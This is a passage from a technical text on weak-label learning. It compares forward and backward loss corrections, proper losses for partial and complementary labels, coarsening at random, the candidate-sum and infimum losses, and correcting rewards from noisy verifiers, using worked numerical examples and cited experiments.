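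Repeating the question doesn't always help. In the earlier sample where six of the first ten sets were {A, B}, suppose that three others were {A, C} and one was {B, C}. The estimated probabilities are then (0.8, 0.4, −0.2). The average backward loss on the ten marks is

0.8 ℓ(q, A) + 0.4 ℓ(q, B) − 0.2 ℓ(q, C),

so the learner gains without limit by making C's loss enormous. The forward logarithmic loss also overfits this sample, since its best report is (0.75, 0.25, 0), but its lowest value is a finite 0.92.

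The problem gets worse with more classes. With ten classes, a learner that gives the excluded class a probability of 0.001 and spreads the rest evenly has a backward loss of about −35 on that example. The Brier loss avoids the problem because it never exceeds 2. With three classes, its backward version for {A, B} has a minimum of −0.5 at the report (0.5, 0.5, 0).

### Restoring the floor

Yoshida and colleagues found a condition under which a proper loss on weak labels is bounded from below. It is easiest to state in terms of the raw scores that a neural network produces, one for each answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Let v = (v_A, v_B, v_C) be the scores, shifted so that they add up to zero, and let

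F(v) = ln(e^{v_A} + e^{v_B} + e^{v_C}).

The ordinary logarithmic loss when A is true is F(v) − v_A, and the backward loss for {A, B} is F(v) − (v_A + v_B − v_C). With scores of (t, t, −2t), the bracketed term equals 4t, while F(v) is only about t + 0.69. The loss is therefore about 0.69 − 3t, which decreases without bound as t grows.

For a general convex function F and set S, the loss is F(v) − r_S · v, where r_S is the virtual label for S, such as (1, 1, −1) for {A, B}. Yoshida and colleagues prove that the loss is proper and has a floor if

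F(v) − max_S (r_S · v)

is bounded from below. In other words, F must keep up with the largest of these weighted sums as the scores grow. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The condition also has a meaning in Savage's geometry. The loss for {A, B} is the height, at the virtual label (1, 1, −1), of the flat surface that touches the hill H at the learner's report. If H extends beyond the valid probabilities as a concave function with a finite value at (1, 1, −1), no touching surface can pass below that value there. For the Brier loss, this extension is 1 − Σq², which equals −2 at the virtual label. The hill for the logarithmic loss becomes infinitely steep at the edge of the valid probabilities, so its touching surfaces can be arbitrarily low at the virtual label.

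Yoshida and colleagues repair an unbounded loss by adding a penalty on large scores, (k/2) Σ_y |v_y|^α, with k > 0 and α > 1, which they call generalized logit squeezing. Because the penalty grows faster than the scores, it eventually outweighs the falling term. In the example with scores of (t, t, −2t), taking α = 2 and k = 0.1 changes the loss to about 0.69 − 3t + 0.3t², which has a minimum of about −6.8 at t = 5.

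Adding a penalty normally biases a model's probabilities, but this loss stays proper because the penalty becomes part of F and so also changes how scores translate into probabilities. With α = 2, the probability of an answer is its softmax value plus k times its score. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and k = 0.1, the best scores are about (0.37, −0.05, −0.32). Their softmax is (0.463, 0.305, 0.232), and adding a tenth of each score gives the true probabilities. The softmax values alone rank the answers correctly but are too close together to be used as the probabilities.

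### A family that contains both corrections

Bacaicoa-Barber and Cid-Sueiro (2025), in *A Unified View of Forward and Backward Losses*, put the two constructions into a single formula:

ℓ(q, S) = Σ_j B_{j,S} φ(Fq, j).

In this formula F is a matrix, not the function in Yoshida and colleagues' condition. F converts the report into a forecast, φ scores that forecast for each possible outcome j, and the matrix B combines the scores. Backward correction sets B = M⁺ and leaves the report unchanged, while forward correction sets F = M and leaves the scores unchanged.

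Their theorem gives a sufficient condition for any member of this family to be strictly proper. The loss φ must be strictly proper, the columns of F must be linearly independent lists of probabilities, and F must equal BM. To see why, average the loss over the sets the rater produces. The weights on the scores become BMp, which equals Fp, so the expected loss is

Σ_j (Fp)_j φ(Fq, j).

This is the ordinary expected loss for forecasting Fq when the true frequencies are Fp. It is lowest only when Fq = Fp, which means q = p because the columns of F are linearly independent.

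The family also includes mixtures of the two corrections. Suppose a rater produces a complementary label in two stages, first drawing half of the wrong classes at random and then naming one of them. The mixing matrix is then a product of two matrices, one for each stage, and the designer can correct for the first stage forwards and the second backwards. Bacaicoa-Barber and Cid-Sueiro show that the combined loss keeps the lower bound and convexity of φ if the entries of B are non-negative and its columns add up to 1. Forward correction always meets this condition, but an inverse of M almost never does because it usually has negative entries.

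The losses also differ in how precisely they estimate the probabilities. When a rater uses more sets than there are answers, M has many left inverses, and each gives a different backward loss. All these losses are proper, but some waste data. Consider a rater who names the true answer half the time and otherwise behaves like the even-handed rater. One backward loss ignores all the pairs, and another ignores all the single answers. The table shows how many marks each method needs to estimate the probability of A as precisely as one ordinary label does, when the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the sample is large.

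| Method | Marks per ordinary label |
|---|---|
| Backward, using only the pairs | 6.0 |
| Backward, using only the single answers | 2.0 |
| Forward, Brier | 1.6 |
| Forward, logarithmic | 1.5 |

The best possible backward loss would also need 1.5 marks, but its weights depend on how often the rater marks each set, which is unknown in advance and differs from question to question. Bacaicoa-Barber and Cid-Sueiro conclude that forward losses reach the lowest variance without these frequencies. That is true of the logarithmic loss in large samples. The forward Brier loss gives errors in common and rare sets the same weight, so its variance can be slightly above the lowest, as it is here.

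They tested the losses on three kinds of label:

- Noisy labels, where the rater names one class and is sometimes wrong. The data were banknote measurements, handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and 4,000 artificial points from four overlapping clusters, for which the true probabilities are known.
- Complementary labels on the same data, apart from the banknotes.
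- Partial labels on the digits, CIFAR-10 and the artificial points.

Forward correction had the highest median accuracy with all three kinds of label. On the artificial points, its probabilities were also the closest to the true ones. The mixed losses usually came second and the plain backward losses last. With partial labels, choosing a better inverse or making the backward losses convex improved their results, but neither change was enough to match forward correction. Forward correction also did best on Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, but that test was run only once. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests with noisy labels used only four runs each, and most experiments gave the learner the exact mixing matrix.

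Bacaicoa-Barber and Cid-Sueiro argue that training difficulties alone don't explain the poor results of backward correction, because its estimates can never have lower variance than those of forward correction. But with complementary labels, there are exactly as many possible marks as classes, so M has only one inverse. For repeated marks on a single question, both corrections then give the same estimate whenever that estimate is a valid set of probabilities. The variance result therefore gives forward correction no advantage in this case, and a likelier explanation for backward correction's worse results is that its loss has no lower bound.

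### Results with complementary labels

Yoshida and colleagues tested that explanation. They gave each image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 a random complementary label and trained models with three versions of the backward logarithmic loss. The first had no lower bound. The second used gradient ascent, a common fix that moves the model uphill whenever part of the estimated loss turns negative. This bounds the objective but makes it improper. The third used generalized logit squeezing with α = 2. The table gives mean test accuracy over 16 runs. For the first two losses, the results are after tuning weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights.

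| Loss | MNIST, linear model | MNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 83.6% | 83.3% | 29.6% | 30.0% |
| With gradient ascent | 80.6% | 89.2% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| With logit squeezing | 83.8% | 88.6% | 49.7% | 50.0% |

The floor made almost no difference to the linear model, which is too simple to memorize individual examples. For the two deep networks, squeezing added about 20 percentage points to the accuracy of the plain backward loss. As the theory predicts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose as α fell towards 1, then dropped to about the level of the other two losses once α was below 1 and the floor was no longer guaranteed. The comparison didn't include a forward loss, so it doesn't show whether a repaired backward loss can match one.

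*Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compares forward correction with two backward losses that have makeshift floors, one that limits negative losses and one that uses gradient ascent. Each result is the mean test accuracy over three runs with the same type of network. The human labels come from the crowd workers of *CLImage*.

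| Images and labels | Forward | Backward, limited | Backward, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random wrong class | 65.0% | 47.3% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels | 39.3% | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-100, random wrong class | 5.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, restricted choice | 46.7% | 9.6% | 1.1% |

Forward correction does better in every row, but it barely learns with 100 classes and complementary labels, which each name a random wrong class. This is because Van Rooyen and Williamson's Clarity is 1/(K − 1) for K classes, so 50,000 complementary labels on CIFAR-100 are equivalent to at most about 505 ordinary ones, or five per class.

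In the last row, Mai and colleagues changed the labelling procedure instead of the loss. They grouped similar-looking images and gave each group a fixed set of four randomly chosen labels. For each image, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then picked one of the group's four labels that did not fit. As a result, each true class tends to produce only a few different complementary labels, and each label carries more information about the class. When the same model instead named each image's class directly, training on its answers gave only 36.5% accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours complementary labels, because the researchers also used five true labels per class to estimate the mixing matrix.

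This row is also a less fair test of the backward losses than the rows with random wrong classes. Mai and colleagues note that these losses rely heavily on the assumption that every wrong class is equally likely, which the restricted procedure deliberately breaks.

### When the mixing matrix is too large to write down

An obvious objection to both corrections is that nobody can write down M for free-text answers. It would need a column for every possible essay or program. Backward correction depends on an inverse of the whole table, but the forward logarithmic loss needs much less. For a mark S, it is

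−ln Σ_y M_{S,y} q_y,

which uses only the row for the mark that the rater actually gave. The designer needs a way to calculate, for any proposed answer, how likely the rater would be to give that mark if the answer were the true one. A table of all answers and marks is unnecessary.

The sum still runs over every possible answer. We can estimate it by sampling answers from the language model and averaging M_{S,y} over them, but this works badly when compatible answers are rare, since a sample with none of them gives an infinite loss. Sometimes the structure of the problem makes an exact calculation possible. *A General Framework for Learning from Weak Supervision* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers feedback on a whole group of items, such as "three of these ten are positive". A group of L items with K classes has K^L possible labellings. The paper's method tracks only what the feedback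 depends on, such as the number of positives so far, so the computation grows in proportion to L. It trains on the likelihood of the feedback, without inverting M.

If the rater only passes or fails a single proposed answer, the designer can replace M with two error rates. The false-positive rate, ρ⁺, is the chance that the rater accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate, ρ⁻, is the chance that the rater rejects a correct one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. If the learner reports a probability c that its answer is correct, forward correction turns this into a probability of acceptance,

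ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)c,

and scores it against the verdict. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, a report of 0.7 becomes 0.59. The rank condition now only requires that ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ is not equal to 1.

The counterpart of backward correction for rewards subtracts ρ⁺ from the verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and divides the result by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With the same error rates, a pass earns 1.29 and a fail earns −0.14, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) estimated the error rates of existing reward models, which grade answers, and corrected their rewards during training. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. As ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ approaches 1, the corrected rewards become very large, and small errors in the estimated rates change them substantially.

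Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies, that a forward method needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻, to train a model to give better answers. One such method rewards a pass with ρ⁻ and a fail with −(1 − ρ⁻). Correct answers then average 0, and wrong ones average −(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate. As long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, wrong answers score lower on average, and ρ⁺ affects only the size of the difference. But a learner that must report a truthful probability of being correct needs both rates.

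Two error rates are enough only if the rater treats all correct answers alike and all wrong answers alike. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker, working without an answer key, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Suppose this checker also accepts 90% of correct answers, and the stronger model is right 70% of the time. The checker would then accept about 88% of the stronger model's answers. If the designer still used the error rates measured on the weak model, the forward loss would reward the stronger model for reporting a 96% chance of being correct.

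## When the rater's way of choosing the set is unknown

Both corrections use the mixing matrix, which designers rarely have. Cid-Sueiro notes that nobody can estimate it from the marked sets alone. A designer can still get truthful probabilities by choosing a loss that is proper for many raters at once, or by measuring the rater's habits on some items with known answers.

### One loss for many raters

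Consider a rater who sometimes marks the true answer alone and otherwise adds one wrong answer, choosing evenly between the two. The chance of an extra answer is α when A is true, β when B is true and γ when C is true, and the designer knows none of these rates. When A is true, the average loss is

(1 − α) ℓ(q, {A}) + (α/2) [ℓ(q, {A, B}) + ℓ(q, {A, C})].

The designer wants this average to equal the ordinary loss ℓ(q, A) for every α. At α = 0, that requires ℓ(q, {A}) = ℓ(q, A). At α = 1, it requires the losses for {A, B} and {A, C} to average ℓ(q, A). Repeating this for B and C gives six equations for the six possible sets. In their solution, a single answer has its ordinary loss and a pair has the subtraction loss, which is ℓ(q, A) + ℓ(q, B) − ℓ(q, C) for {A, B}. When α is between 0 and 1, the average is a mix of the two cases, so it still equals ℓ(q, A). The rate can therefore differ among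 the three answers and from question to question.

Cid-Sueiro generalizes this by having the designer list some patterns of marking for each possible true answer, each pattern being a possible column of the mixing matrix. In the example, the patterns for A are "always {A}" and "{A, B} or {A, C} with equal chances". These patterns and all their valid combinations make up the *ambiguity set* for A. The designer then solves for a loss whose average is ℓ(q, A) under every pattern listed for A, and likewise for the other answers.

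A solution exists if all the patterns are linearly independent and there are as many patterns as there are possible marks. This limits how much can be unknown about how the rater chooses the set. With six possible marks, there can be six patterns, or two for each of three answers. Cid-Sueiro also proved that the resulting loss is not proper for any rater outside the ambiguity sets, unless the ordinary loss is degenerate.

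The loss again has Savage's form, with a virtual label in place of the true answer, but the virtual label now comes from the patterns instead of the inverse of a known mixing matrix. "Always {A, B}" equals A's pair pattern plus B's minus C's, so the virtual label for {A, B} is (1, 1, −1). The set {A} has the ordinary label (1, 0, 0). Cid-Sueiro proved that every proper loss on sets has this form for some choice of patterns.

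*Consistency of Losses for Learning from Weak Labels* (Cid-Sueiro, García-García and Santos-Rodríguez, 2014) gives a formula for more answers. If the rater marks m of K answers, the virtual label is 1 for each marked answer and −(m − 1)/(K − m) for each unmarked one. With four answers and two marked, each unmarked answer gets −1/2. On average, the negative entries cancel the 1s given to wrong answers if every wrong answer is equally likely to be marked. The number of wrong answers marked can depend on which answer is correct, but the rater must never mark all K answers, because the formula would then divide by zero.

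### Five kinds of rater

Cid-Sueiro compares five scenarios with three answers, and asks in which of them a loss can be proper without knowledge of the rates.

| Scenario | Marks when A is true | Proper loss with unknown rates? |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | {A} | Yes, as there are no rates |
| Noisy single labels | {A}, or by mistake {B} or {C} | No |
| Missing labels | {A} or nothing | No |
| Truth and perhaps one random extra | {A}, {A, B} or {A, C} | Yes |
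| Truth and independent extras | {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} or {A, B, C} | No |

When labels can be missing, the loss for a blank would have to equal ℓ(q, A) if the rater never answers when A is true and ℓ(q, B) if the rater never answers when B is true, and no loss can equal both. The earlier rater, who skips half of the cases where A is true, leaves 25% of items blank and marks 25% A, 30% B and 20% C. A rater who skips a quarter of all cases produces the same percentages if the true probabilities of A, B and C are (0.33, 0.40, 0.27).

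Noisy single labels are ambiguous in the same way. Labels that are 50% A, 30% B and 20% C could come from a perfect rater and true probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), or from a rater who errs 20% of the time and true probabilities of (0.57, 0.29, 0.14). The learner still ranks the answers correctly if the error rate is the same for every answer and isn't too high. For example, when the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the rater errs 20% of the time, an ordinary proper loss leads the learner to predict (0.45, 0.31, 0.24). Cid-Sueiro and colleagues worked out which mixing matrices preserve the ranking in general, a larger family than those that preserve the probabilities.

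Losses fail when the rater adds wrong answers independently, because the rater can mark all three answers, which is as uninformative as marking none. A learner can sometimes get around this by counting how often each set appears. Let α be the chance that the rater adds each wrong answer when A is true. Then {A} has frequency p_A(1 − α)², and the frequencies of {A, B} and {A, C} minus that of {B, C} total 2p_A α(1 − α). Dividing the second quantity by the first gives 2α/(1 − α), from which the learner can find α and then p_A. This works only if the rater adds wrong answers independently and α is the same in all the cases that the learner pools.

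### What happens when the family is wrong

Cid-Sueiro works through a rater who doesn't choose the extra answer evenly.

| Truth | Marked alone | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 40% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 30% | – | 20% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 20% | – |

With true probabilities of (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), the rater marks C alone in 24% of cases, {A, C} in 12.5%, {B, C} in 11% and {A, B} in 22.5%. The virtual labels then give C an estimate of 0.24 + 0.125 + 0.11 − 0.225 = 0.25. The learner reports (0.465, 0.285, 0.25), which ranks B above C although C is more than twice as likely.

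The Brier and logarithmic losses give the same wrong answer, because the best report under both is the average virtual label. The two can differ if that average has a negative entry. More data would not reveal the mistake, because a rater who did choose extras evenly would produce the same frequencies if the true probabilities were (0.465, 0.285, 0.25). In this example the learner still picks A, which is correct, but Cid-Sueiro shows that a wrong ambiguity set always changes the best answer for some true probabilities.

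### Coarsening at random

Statisticians met the same problem in data that are rounded, censored or missing. A patient's survival time may be "more than five years", for example, which is a set of possible values. Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore how the data became coarse. Their main condition is that the data are *coarsened at random*. For a rater, this means that a given set is equally likely to be marked whichever of its members is the truth:

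M_{S,y} = c_S for every answer y in S.

They also require that the quantities governing the coarsening be distinct from those governing the data.

The even-handed rater meets the condition, since the chance of marking {A, B} is 1/2 whether A or B is true. So does a rater who marks {A, B} in half of the cases where either is true and otherwise names the true answer alone. A learner that discards this rater's pairs would see 42% A, 25% B and 33% C instead of the true 50%, 30% and 20%. *Analyzing Coarsened and Missing Data by Imputation Methods* (van der Burg et al., 2025) notes that discarding coarse observations leaves results unbiased under a stronger condition, coarsening *completely* at random.

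Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, use the Monty Hall problem to show what goes wrong without the condition. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it. Suppose he opens C. A contestant who considers only that the car is in the remaining set, {A, B}, will give each door a probability of 1/2. But the host has to open C if the car is behind B, whereas he can open either B or C if it is behind A. If he tosses a coin to choose between them, the car is behind B with probability 2/3.

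No behaviour by the host would make the simple calculation right for both of his possible moves. If he always opened C when the car was behind A, then he would be equally likely to leave {A, B} whether the car was behind A or B, and 1/2 would be correct. But whenever he opened B, the car would certainly be behind C. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition often fails like this when sets overlap. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives the example of a die roll that is reported as either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". If a roll of 3 or 4 is equally likely to lead to either report, then after the report "1 to 4", a 1 is twice as likely as a 3. Here too, no way of choosing between the reports would satisfy the condition.

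The condition is guaranteed to hold only when no two sets overlap. Such sets don't help a learner much, as the example of the rater who marks {A, B} or {C} showed. Grünwald and Halpern also describe a procedure that satisfies the condition with overlapping sets. Someone chooses a question at random, without regard to the truth, and the rater answers it correctly. One example is choosing at random among "is it A?", "is it B?" and "is it C?", which also meets the rank condition. A designer who controls the questions can therefore make the condition hold.

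### The candidate-sum loss

When the condition holds, a very simple loss is proper. The candidate-sum loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability on the marked set:

ℓ(q, S) = −ln Σ_{y∈S} q_y.

If the rater marks {A, B}, a report of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a loss of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

To see why it is proper, start from the forward logarithmic loss, which scores the learner's forecast of the marked set. Assume that the rater always includes the truth. Under coarsening at random, every answer in S has the same entry c_S in the mixing matrix, and every answer outside S has an entry of 0. The forward loss is then

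−ln Σ_y M_{S,y} q_y = −ln c_S − ln Σ_{y∈S} q_y.

The term −ln c_S is the same for every report, so dropping it doesn't change which report is best. Dropping it leaves the candidate-sum loss, which the designer can compute without knowing c_S. Since the forward loss is proper for this rater, the candidate-sum loss is too, and it is strictly proper if the rank condition holds.

The candidate-sum loss therefore works for a family of raters, as Cid-Sueiro's loss does, but the two families differ. Suppose a rater marks A or B alone whenever it is true, but is unsure about C and, when C is true, marks it together with A or B, each half the time. The marks are {A} in 50% of cases, {B} in 30%, and {A, C} and {B, C} in 10% each. Cid-Sueiro's loss recovers the true probabilities, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), because the rater chooses the extra answer evenly. The candidate-sum loss is minimized at (0.6, 0.4, 0),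 because every pair contains A or B and can be explained without C.

Suppose the rater marks {A, B} in half of the cases where either is true and otherwise marks only the true answer. This rater satisfies coarsening at random, and the candidate-sum loss recovers the true probabilities, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Cid-Sueiro's loss does not recover them, because C is never marked when it is false. If it is built from the Brier loss, its expected value is lowest at (0.55, 0.45, 0).

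In the Monty Hall problem, the candidate-sum loss leads to a larger error than the naive contestant makes. Suppose a learner sees many shows in which the contestant picks A. The remaining set is {A, B} half the time and {A, C} the other half. A is in both, so a report of (1, 0, 0) has a loss of zero on every show. The learner becomes certain that the contestant's first choice is right, though it is right only a third of the time. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) notes that when an analyst applies expectation-maximization without modelling how the sets came about, it depends on coarsening at random for the same reason.

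### A rater with a favourite wrong answer

Suppose a rater always marks two answers, including the true one, but favours B as the extra.

| Marked set | A is true | B is true | C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| {B, C} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With true probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rater marks {A, B} in 60% of cases, {A, C} in 7% and {B, C} in 33%. The expected candidate-sum loss is

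−0.60 ln(q_A + q_B) − 0.07 ln(q_A + q_C) − 0.33 ln(q_B + q_C).

The set {A, B} is so common that the learner does best by giving C zero probability. The first term is then zero, and the sum of the other two is lowest when q_A and q_B are in the ratio 7 to 33. The best report is therefore (0.175, 0.825, 0), with an expected loss of 0.19, compared with 0.39 for reporting the true probabilities. The learner confidently answers B when A is the most likely, and it rules out C, which is right a fifth of the time.

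The subtraction loss also fails. Its virtual labels average (0.34, 0.86, −0.2), which isn't a valid set of probabilities. The Brier version has its lowest expected loss at (0.24, 0.76, 0), and the logarithmic version has no minimum. The forward loss still recovers (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) if it uses this rater's own matrix, which meets the rank condition.

The set frequencies can sometimes show that coarsening at random fails. Grünwald and Halpern consider a rater who marks only pairs, in a setting where all three answers are possible. Coarsening at random then requires each pair to have a chance of exactly 1/2 given either of its members, which is true only of the even-handed rater. Under this condition, no pair can appear in more than half of all cases, but here {A, B} appears in 60%.

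This test depends on knowing that C is sometimes right. Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1997 theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any set frequencies are compatible with coarsening at random for some true probabilities. Here those probabilities are (0.175, 0.825, 0), and they also minimize the candidate-sum loss, which assumes coarsening at random. If C never occurred, {A, C} would always mean A and {B, C} would always mean B, and a rater who marked {A, B} 60% of the time, whether A or B was right, would produce exactly these set frequencies.

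### "Proper" partial labels

Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*, use the word "proper" for the labels instead of the loss. They call a partial-label problem proper if

p(S | x, y) = C(x, S) when y is in S, and 0 otherwise,

where x is the question and C is any function of the question and the set. This is coarsening at random applied separately to each question, together with the requirement that the truth is always in the set. It covers several earlier assumptions, including a complementary label chosen at random and a set drawn evenly from all those that contain the truth.

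Wu and colleagues prove that the condition is equivalent to a rule for interpreting a set. Given S, the probability that a member is the truth is its original probability divided by the total probability of all members of S. Expectation-maximization used this rule to divide the credit for {A, B} for the even-handed rater, but the same calculation gives the wrong answer in the Monty Hall problem.

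Their training method weights the ordinary loss of each marked answer by this probability. With the true weights, the weighted loss averages to the ordinary expected loss, so any proper loss stays proper. But the true weights depend on the probabilities that training is meant to estimate, so the method starts with equal probabilities and updates the weights as the model trains. With the logarithmic loss, this is a gradual form of expectation-maximization for the candidate-sum loss. Wu and colleagues point out that two earlier methods, derived from different reasoning, use the same algorithm.

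Proper labels are not enough to make a loss strictly proper, because the rank condition can still fail. The rater who marks {A, B} or {C} has proper labels, with C(x, S) = 1 for both sets. If the algorithm starts from equal probabilities, it splits the credit for {A, B} evenly and stops at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If it starts from the true probabilities, it stays there, so the division between A and B depends entirely on where training begins.

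### When the extra answers depend on the question

Human raters usually add answers that look plausible for the particular item, and researchers call the resulting sets instance-dependent. *Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Imprecise Class Labels* (2025) points out that for such sets no single mixing matrix applies to all items, so methods that estimate one don't work.

The candidate-sum loss may still be proper, because the function C in Wu and colleagues' definition can vary with the question. If a blurred photograph could show a wolf or a husky, and the rater marks both whichever animal it shows, the condition holds. It fails if the rater has information that the learner lacks. Suppose the rater knows each animal's species, and marks {husky} for every husky but {wolf, husky} for every wolf. "Husky" is then in every set, so the candidate-sum loss is lowest for a learner that labels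 all of these animals huskies.

Recent methods mostly try to find the true answer in each set instead of correcting the loss:

- Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Instance Entanglement in Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning*, address confusion between similar classes whose items share both features and candidate labels. They create altered versions of each item that emphasize the features of one class, align the versions that belong to the same class, and penalize the more ambiguous labels more heavily.
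- Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Optimal Label Selection for Robust Prompt Learning under Partial Labels*, pick one label using the sets of similar images, and another by matching a whole batch of images to labels at the lowest total cost. They then train on both picks as if they were correct.

Training on labels picked from the sets can raise accuracy, but it isn't a proper objective. Always picking the most probable candidate means scoring the report against the most favourable answer in the set, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1.

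*Tuning the Right Foundation Models is What you Need* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods designed for instance-dependent sets. A neural network ranked the labels for each image, and the highest-ranked labels went into the set. The table gives test accuracy with a ResNet-34 network and with CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of images and text.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100, CLIP | Aircraft, ResNet-34 | Aircraft, CLIP |
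|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP | 64.6% | 82.6% | 77.9% | 73.0% |
| IDGP | 62.3% | 82.4% | 72.5% | 61.4% |
| ABLE | 63.9% | 82.1% | 74.1% | 73.5% |

On CIFAR-100, switching to CLIP added about 18 to 20 percentage points, while the three methods differed by at most 2.3 points with the same network. IDGP models how the sets arise, but it was no more accurate than the others. On the aircraft photographs, CLIP did worse than a ResNet-34 pretrained on other images. *Diffusion Disambiguation Models for Partial Label Learning* (2025) reports 81.6% on CIFAR-100 with instance-dependent sets, using CLIP features. This is close to the results of He and colleagues, though the two tests may not have used the same sets.

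These results measure accuracy on photographs in which a careful viewer can usually tell the answer, so they don't show whether the models give truthful probabilities. If the answer to each question is certain and always in the set, a learner that reports it with certainty has a candidate-sum loss of zero, however the rater chooses the other answers. The rater's habits do much more harm when questions that look identical have different answers.

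### Measuring the rater on a few labelled items

If some items have both a known answer and a mark from the rater, the designer can estimate the mixing matrix by counting. Bacaicoa-Barber and Cid-Sueiro did this in their test on clothing photographs, and Mai and colleagues needed only five true labels per class for their restricted complementary labels. This worked partly because each item had a single label, so the tables were small. For sets drawn from ten classes, the full matrix has 1,023 rows and 10 columns. *Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Imprecise Class Labels* describes how to make the estimate feasible by assuming that each label enters the set independently, but a rater whose label choices are correlated would violate that assumption.

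Estimating even a small matrix can require many labelled items. Suppose the designer checks 50 items whose true answer is A, marked by the rater who favours B. On average, 45 of them will have the set {A, B}. If the designer sees 46, the estimated entry is 0.92 instead of 0.90. Even if the rest of the matrix is exactly right and the learner has unlimited marked sets, the forward loss would then lead it to report (0.55, 0.19, 0.26). That one extra item moves B from 0.30 to 0.19 and puts it below C. The result is this sensitive because it relies on {A, C}, which the rater seldom marks. With the even-handed rater, an error of the same size moves B and C by only 0.02.

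Another approach needs fewer correct labels because it uses a classifier's predictions in place of the known answers. *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) uses satellite images labelled by several unreliable sources. It trains a classifier on a small set of correct labels, then estimates each source's matrix by comparing the classifier's predictions with that source's labels. The classifier's mistakes cause errors in the estimate. Suppose that among the items it classifies as A, 5% are really B and 5% are really C. The rater who favours B never leaves out the truth, but would appear to leave out A in 7% of these items.

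Some methods use no correct labels. They can work, despite the ambiguity within one group of identical questions, if the same matrix applies to other questions with nearly certain answers. When the answer is certainly A, the frequency with which the rater marks each set gives the matrix's column for A. Such questions are hard to find without knowing the answers. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) estimates the matrix for noisy single labels from the noisy labels alone. It assumes that errors depend only on the true class and that each label is more likely for its own class than for any other. A rater who makes more mistakes on blurred photographs than on clear ones of the same class violates the first assumption.

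## Scoring against the most favourable answer in the set

All the losses so far rely on some assumption about how the rater chooses sets. Cabannes, Rudi and Bach (2020), in *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss*, regard knowledge of the labelling process as a strong requirement and propose a loss that uses only the marked set. It compares the learner's report with each answer in the set and keeps the smallest loss:

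ℓ_inf(q, S) = min_{y∈S} ℓ(q, y).

The infimum loss is the smallest loss over the answers in the set, the average loss is the mean, and the supremum loss is the largest. Suppose the rater marks {A, B} and the learner reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The Brier loss would be 0.38 if A were true and 0.78 if B were true, so the infimum loss is 0.38, the average loss 0.58 and the supremum loss 0.78.

### The case for optimism

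Hüllermeier argues for the infimum loss with the example of fitting a straight line to measurements known only to lie within intervals. Some choices of exact values, one from each interval, fall close to a line, while others are scattered. If the analyst has good reason to expect a line, the values close to one are more plausible. The choice of model therefore helps to identify the exact values, which Hüllermeier calls data disambiguation. Fitting the line with each interval scored at its most favourable point finds the line and the exact values together. He acknowledges that this takes the expectation of a line for granted.

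A learner that cannot tell questions apart has no such pattern to rely on. If nothing is known about the rater, many true probabilities could have produced the same sets. Cabannes and colleagues choose among them using a more general preference, for predictability. They pick the probabilities under which the best possible report has the lowest expected loss, and prove that minimizing the infimum loss is equivalent. In his thesis, *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Labeling* (2022), Cabannes describes the aim as an "optimistic" function that matches most of the observations.

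They prove that the infimum loss recovers the right answers under two conditions. For each question, exactly one answer must appear in every set that the rater might mark, and that answer must be the best one to give. Marked sets can provide evidence about the first condition but not the second. In the Monty Hall problem, the first condition holds because the contestant's door is in every remaining set, but the second fails because that door hides the car only a third of the time.

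If the true answer is certain and always in the set, the second condition follows from the first. A wrong answer will then sometimes fall outside the set, which exposes the mistake. Suppose the infimum loss is 1 when the learner's answer is outside the set and 0 when it is inside. If every wrong answer is missing from at least a tenth of the sets, the learner's error rate is at most ten times its average infimum loss.

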